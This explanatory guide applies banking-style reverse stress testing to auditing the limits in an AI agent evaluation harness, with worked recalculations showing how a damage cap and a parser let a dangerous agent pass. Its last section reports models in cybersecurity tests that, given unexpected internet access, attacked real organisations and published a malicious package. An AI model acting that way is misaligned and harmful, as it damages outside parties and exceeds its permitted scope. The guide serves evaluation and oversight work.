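Reverse stress testing can help auditors think of other scenarios. An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario and estimates the damage, while a reverse stress test starts with a disastrous outcome and works back to what could cause it. The PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing* rules require British banks to test their business plans "to failure", estimate how likely the causes are, and act if the risk is unacceptably high. The PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2015) guidance defines failure as the point where the market loses confidence and the bank can't carry on its business, which may come well before it runs out of money. The central bank of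 the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) describes adjusting a scenario until the bank reaches such a point.

For the example harness, the disastrous outcome is that the company approves a dangerous agent, so the tester asks how much damage an agent could do and still pass. Because of the cap, one run can add at most $25 ($50,000/2,000) to the average. An otherwise harmless agent could have 19 accidents, each costing anything from $50,000 to $999,999, and still pass with an average below $500. An agent that does $1 million of damage in every run also passes, with an average of $0.

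The European Central Bank tried the method on a large scale in its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, published in 2026. In it, 110 banks each designed a geopolitical crisis that would reduce their main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. Some needed much larger shocks than others to reach this target. The ECB explains that a bank that needs an implausibly severe shock may have little risk, or may have a model that doesn't respond enough to the scenario. The same two explanations are possible when a dashboard stays green whatever the input, though in the example the tool is clearly the cause.

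The results also show that reverse stress tests depend on imagination. About a quarter of the banks mentioned a Middle East conflict, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) reports that some banks focused mainly on tariffs. This may not be a mistake, since the ECB had asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, not the most likely one. The reporting form also limited banks to five trigger events.

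### Counting hits and recalculating the result

Steps 1 to 4 show what a limit can do, and step 5 shows how often it affects real results. Inspect users can do much of this with their logs. AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes a function that combines many log files into a table with one row per sample, including token use by default. Inspect Evals recommends storing the reason each run ended, which makes counting easier.

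In the example, the counts are:

| Limit | Runs affected | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | 120 | 6% |
| Top of chart | 13 | 0.65% |
| Damage per run | 10 | 0.5% |
| Crashed runs | 8 | 0.4% |
| Length of damage estimate | 2 | 0.1% |

Counts of limit hits can miss some when one limit sits inside another. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a run has a 15-minute limit and each command has a 3-minute limit. If an agent's calculation needs 5 minutes, the harness stops the command every time, but the run may never reach its own limit. The software that records hits can also be faulty. AISI's changelog for Inspect lists a fix for a bug in which a group of errors could hide the fact that a run had reached a limit.

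Finding no runs that hit a limit doesn't prove that the limit is harmless. With no hits in 2,000 runs, the true hit rate could still be about 0.15%, and the next model may behave differently. Counting the runs that used more than, say, 80% of a limit gives some warning.

In step 6, the auditors recalculate the headline result, repairing one limit at a time and keeping the earlier repairs in place. The original average was based on a total of $597,600 of damage in the 1,992 runs that did not crash.

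- The log still contains the judge's original estimates for the ten clipped runs, which total $1.6 million instead of $500,000.
- The two estimates with seven digits are $1.2 million and $3 million.
- Of the eight crashed runs, six had finished harmless work when the network failed. In the other two, the agent had erased a disk that the scorer needed. A reviewer estimates the damage at $400,000 each.
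- The auditors let the 120 runs that were cut off continue from where they stopped, with a new limit of 4 million tokens. This adds $60,000 of damage in total. Six runs also reach the new limit.

| Calculation | Total damage | Runs counted | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $597,600 | 1,992 | $300 |
| Without the cap | $1,697,600 | 1,992 | $852 |
| With longer estimates accepted | $5,897,600 | 1,992 | $2,961 |
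| With crashed runs included | $6,697,600 | 2,000 | $3,349 |
| With longer runs | $6,757,600 | 2,000 | At least $3,379 |

The result is more than eleven times the original, and the agent now fails the company's test. The average is given as "at least" $3,379 because six runs still haven't finished. Moving the top of the chart doesn't change any of the numbers, but it lets people see the worst runs.

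The recalculation should include a version with all the limits moved, because one limit can hide the effect of another. If the auditors had changed only the parser, the cap would have reduced both large estimates to $50,000, and the average would have risen from $300 to just $350. Changing only the cap would have raised it to $852. Changing both raises it to $2,961, a far larger increase than the two separate increases combined. An auditor who moves one limit at a time and always puts it back would miss most of the problem.

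The new average is still rough, because two runs account for 62% of the damage and the judge model may have scored them incorrectly. But even if those runs had caused no damage, the average would be about $1,279 and the agent would still fail.

Auditors need the raw data to recalculate the average. If the harness had saved only the clipped values, the auditors would have known that ten runs did at least $50,000 of damage each, but they could not have put an upper limit on the average. They would have had to rerun the test or report the average as "at least $300". Reporting it that way would have been enough to stop the company from treating $300 as proof that the agent was below its $500 threshold.

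### Stopping, setting aside or reporting "at least"

A program can handle a value beyond its limit in several ways without hiding the problem, and the best choice depends on how disruptive an interruption would be. Stopping with an error is suitable when the fault is in the program itself. As Inspect Evals puts it, "failing fast is better than silently running broken code". AISI changed Inspect in this way, so that it now raises an error when a damaged log would previously have looked empty.

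Stopping is less attractive during an expensive test or in a system that people depend on. The program can instead set the case aside with its raw data and continue, as long as it shows how many cases it has set aside. If a value is censored at an upper limit, the program can keep it in the results and report it as "at least" that limit.

The harness in the example needs all of these. It should stop if an estimate is missing, because the judge's output format has probably changed. It should set aside runs that crash after the agent has started work. If a run is cut off, it should report the damage as "at least" the amount up to that point. The parser should accept numbers of any length.

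A warning about incomplete results can be short. Loud Camel's developer proposed one after the program's outage, which would report that the program had scored 0 of N items because the reply had an unexpected form. In *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero*, the developer estimates that this warning would have turned a four-day outage into a four-minute fix. The developer also wanted the parser to return only the complete part of a damaged reply, or nothing, instead of rebuilding the reply incorrectly.

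These changes fail if they cause too much trouble. If a test stops every night, someone will eventually add code that ignores the error. A review queue can grow so long that people stop reading it. Testers should repeat steps 3 and 4 after each change, and someone should check a month later that the queue is getting shorter.

### Independent reviewers

Some limits will remain after the repairs because the team considers them reasonable. In step 8, the team gives the register, the test results and the raw logs to people who didn't build the tool and have enough influence to get it changed. These reviewers can ask for evidence supporting the reason for each limit, choose their own extreme cases and object in writing. Bankers call this kind of review "effective challenge".

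ASTQB's *Test Analysis and Design*, part of a syllabus for software testers, explains that tests based on experience can find defects that tests based on a specification or on the code may miss. It adds that the effectiveness of experience-based tests depends heavily on the tester's skills. A reviewer who has investigated real accidents with AI agents would probably think of different cases from one who has only read the harness's code.

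The review fails if the reviewers see only the team's register of limits. They should search part of the code themselves, and finding a limit that isn't in the register is a good reason to repeat the search. Someone senior should also have to answer their objections. The PRA requires a bank's senior management or governing body to review and approve its reverse stress test at least once a year, and sooner if markets or the economy change substantially.

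### Which limits to change first, and which to keep

The share of runs a limit affects, multiplied by the average damage it hides in each, is a better measure of its importance to the result than its hit count. For the token limit, this is 6% of runs times $500, or $30 per run. For the six-digit estimate, it is 0.1% times $2.1 million, or $2,100 per run. Sorting the five limits by hit count would reverse this order, putting the token limit first and the six-digit estimate last.

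Nobody knows at the start of an audit how much hidden damage each limit causes, so the auditors can begin with a plausible worst case for each one and then read a few of the affected runs. A limit that no run has hit can still rank near the top of the auditors' list. The limit in Interactive Brokers' margin formula, for example, had no effect until oil became extremely cheap.

Priority also depends on who uses the result. The chart's top value doesn't affect the company's decision about human approval, because that decision is based on the average. But for a team that watches the chart to find incidents, the top value may be the most harmful of the five limits. If a limit can't change any decision, fixing it can wait, even if runs reach it every day.

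Many limits should stay. The example harness still needs a token limit and can reasonably tolerate network failures. A range check should also stay if it sets corrupt records aside instead of replacing them with zero. The dashboard can keep its $10,000 axis for ordinary runs and list larger runs beside it.

For limits on time, tokens and turns, Inspect Evals suggests having a capable model attempt the task to confirm that the limit is high enough. The guide also says programmers should test settings in which 0 means "no limit". With such a setting, a user who enters 0 to forbid something may instead allow an unlimited amount of it.

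Some limits, such as a block on internet access, protect people outside the test. An audit should check that these limits work and shouldn't loosen them to observe more extreme behaviour.

### What an audit costs

Automated testing is cheap. In the study by Maaz and colleagues, the agent cost an average of $5.87 and took 8.8 minutes for each module (a file or group of files). Each valid bug cost about $9.93 to find, not counting the time people spent checking reports. At similar rates, testing a harness with 50 modules would cost about $290 and take about seven hours of computing, which several agents could share. It would produce about 53 reports, roughly 30 of them valid, and people would need about 13 hours to check all 53 at 15 minutes each. The study used a model from 2025 and looked for ordinary bugs, so an audit for hard-coded limits with a current model could cost more or less.

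Most of the remaining cost is staff time. For a harness as small as the one in the example, the first audit might take an engineer a week or two, plus a few days from reviewers. Continuing the 120 runs would use at most 360 million more tokens, less than a fifth of the 2 billion the original test could have used. Running all 2,000 again with a higher limit would use far more.

Later audits should take less work because the register and tests already exist. The boundary tests can run automatically after every code change, and the harness can publish hit counts with every result. The full procedure is worth repeating when a new generation of models arrives. A small team can start with the tool that affects its most important decision and do only steps 3 to 5. This follows the PRA guidance that reverse stress testing should suit the size and complexity of a firm and its risks.

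### What an audit can't find

An audit can't recover data the tool never saved, make a test's tasks harder, or correct a poor probability estimate, such as the investment bank's 5% for a fall in house prices. The most difficult problem is an outcome the tool has no field for, because there is no limit to find.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this happened in the company's security tests. The models had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. Three models then broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

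A score for such a test normally shows whether the model found the flag. It cannot record that the model attacked a real company, so the harness could have handled every number correctly and still missed the incidents. The earliest dated from April 2026. Anthropic found them in July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the attacks. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

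Testers can add a free-text field for anything unexpected. They can also have a person or a model read transcripts with an open question in mind, such as whether anything happened that the test's designers hadn't planned for. Small samples would not be enough to catch rare events. The three incidents in the July review involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them.
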